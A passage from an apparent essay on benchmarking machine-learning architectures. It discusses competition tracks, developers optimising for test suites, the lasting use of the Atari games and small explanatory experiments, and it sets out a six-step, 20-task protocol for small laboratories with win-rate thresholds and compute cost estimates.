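Separate tracks can make the comparison fairer, but too many would leave too few entries in each to compare. Two levels of pretraining, three computation budgets and two kinds of input make 12 tracks, so 13 entries would average about one per track. Organisers should therefore create a track only for a difference that would otherwise decide the result, such as pretraining. They can also compare results across tracks by running the same system in more than one. After the first AlgoPerf competition, for example, Kasimbeg and colleagues scored the self-tuning winner under the external-tuning rules. It would have come eighth, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra tuning helped.

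Developers will also optimize for any successful suite. Drawing tasks at random for each round makes it harder to prepare for particular tasks, but developers could still train on similar ones, as with the ARC puzzles. Such training is sensible if customers need a system for grid puzzles, but it defeats the purpose of the test if the developer claims that its architecture learns unfamiliar tasks quickly, so entrants should have to disclose it.

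Old test suites can remain useful after developers have learned to score highly on them. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that the Atari games are still useful because researchers understand them well, and recommends analysing individual games instead of trying to raise the overall score.

Much early research needs only a proof of concept. Jordan and colleagues argue that a benchmark can show which algorithm did well but not why, and that small controlled experiments are often more informative. In one of theirs, agents learned to move between four rooms on a grid, and the researchers measured whether different ways of exploring improved an agent's decisions everywhere or only in the places it visited often. A large benchmark would have required more resources without answering that question. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers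 from a major 2022 conference, 91% of those with experiments included benchmarking, but only 35% included explanatory experiments.

Early research doesn't need the full protocol. One clear success is enough to show that a design can do something, and a team that is still exploring shouldn't have to follow a fixed plan. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* notes that, even in psychology, people disagree about whether preregistration suits the development of computational methods. The full protocol becomes necessary when a developer claims that its design is better than others across a range of tasks.

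### A smaller protocol for a small laboratory

A small laboratory can keep the most important protections and test just two systems, one with the new component and one with a standard component in its place:

1. Publish a dated page that states the claim, the main budget, the rule for choosing tasks and the number of wins that would support the claim.
2. Start with a training pipeline that other researchers have already tuned. Change only the component in question, and keep the number of parameters about the same.
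3. Choose the settings with short training runs, giving both systems the same number of trials. Fiorini and colleagues did their initial screening this way and used only validation data, which is separate from the test data, to select models.
4. Draw 20 tasks at random from an existing suite, leaving out any that served for development.
5. Run both systems three times on each task, which makes 120 runs. Publish all the results, including crashes, with the code and one example that others can check.
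6. Ask another group to repeat a few runs of its own choice.

With 20 tasks, the margin of error on the win rate is about 22 percentage points. If the two systems were equally good, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be about 4%, so 15 wins is a reasonable threshold. With 12 wins, the laboratory should report that it could not tell whether the component helps.

For ordinary language models, the cheapest version of ArchSpace's first phase is a good alternative. The five runs for a new design take 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations in total. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed would take about 100 hours and cost roughly $250 at the rate used for The Well. ArchSpace has already published the baselines. The runs test how performance changes with model size and computation, which the 20-task protocol doesn't, but they cover only one kind of task.

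With 15 or more wins, a laboratory could report the individual scores and claim that its component improves results in this pipeline, at this size, on most tasks like those in the suite. It could not claim to beat the best conventional systems, because it has not tuned and run them itself. Published scores from the same pipeline would give readers a rough comparison if the laboratory says where they came from. The laboratory would also have no evidence about larger models or other kinds of task.
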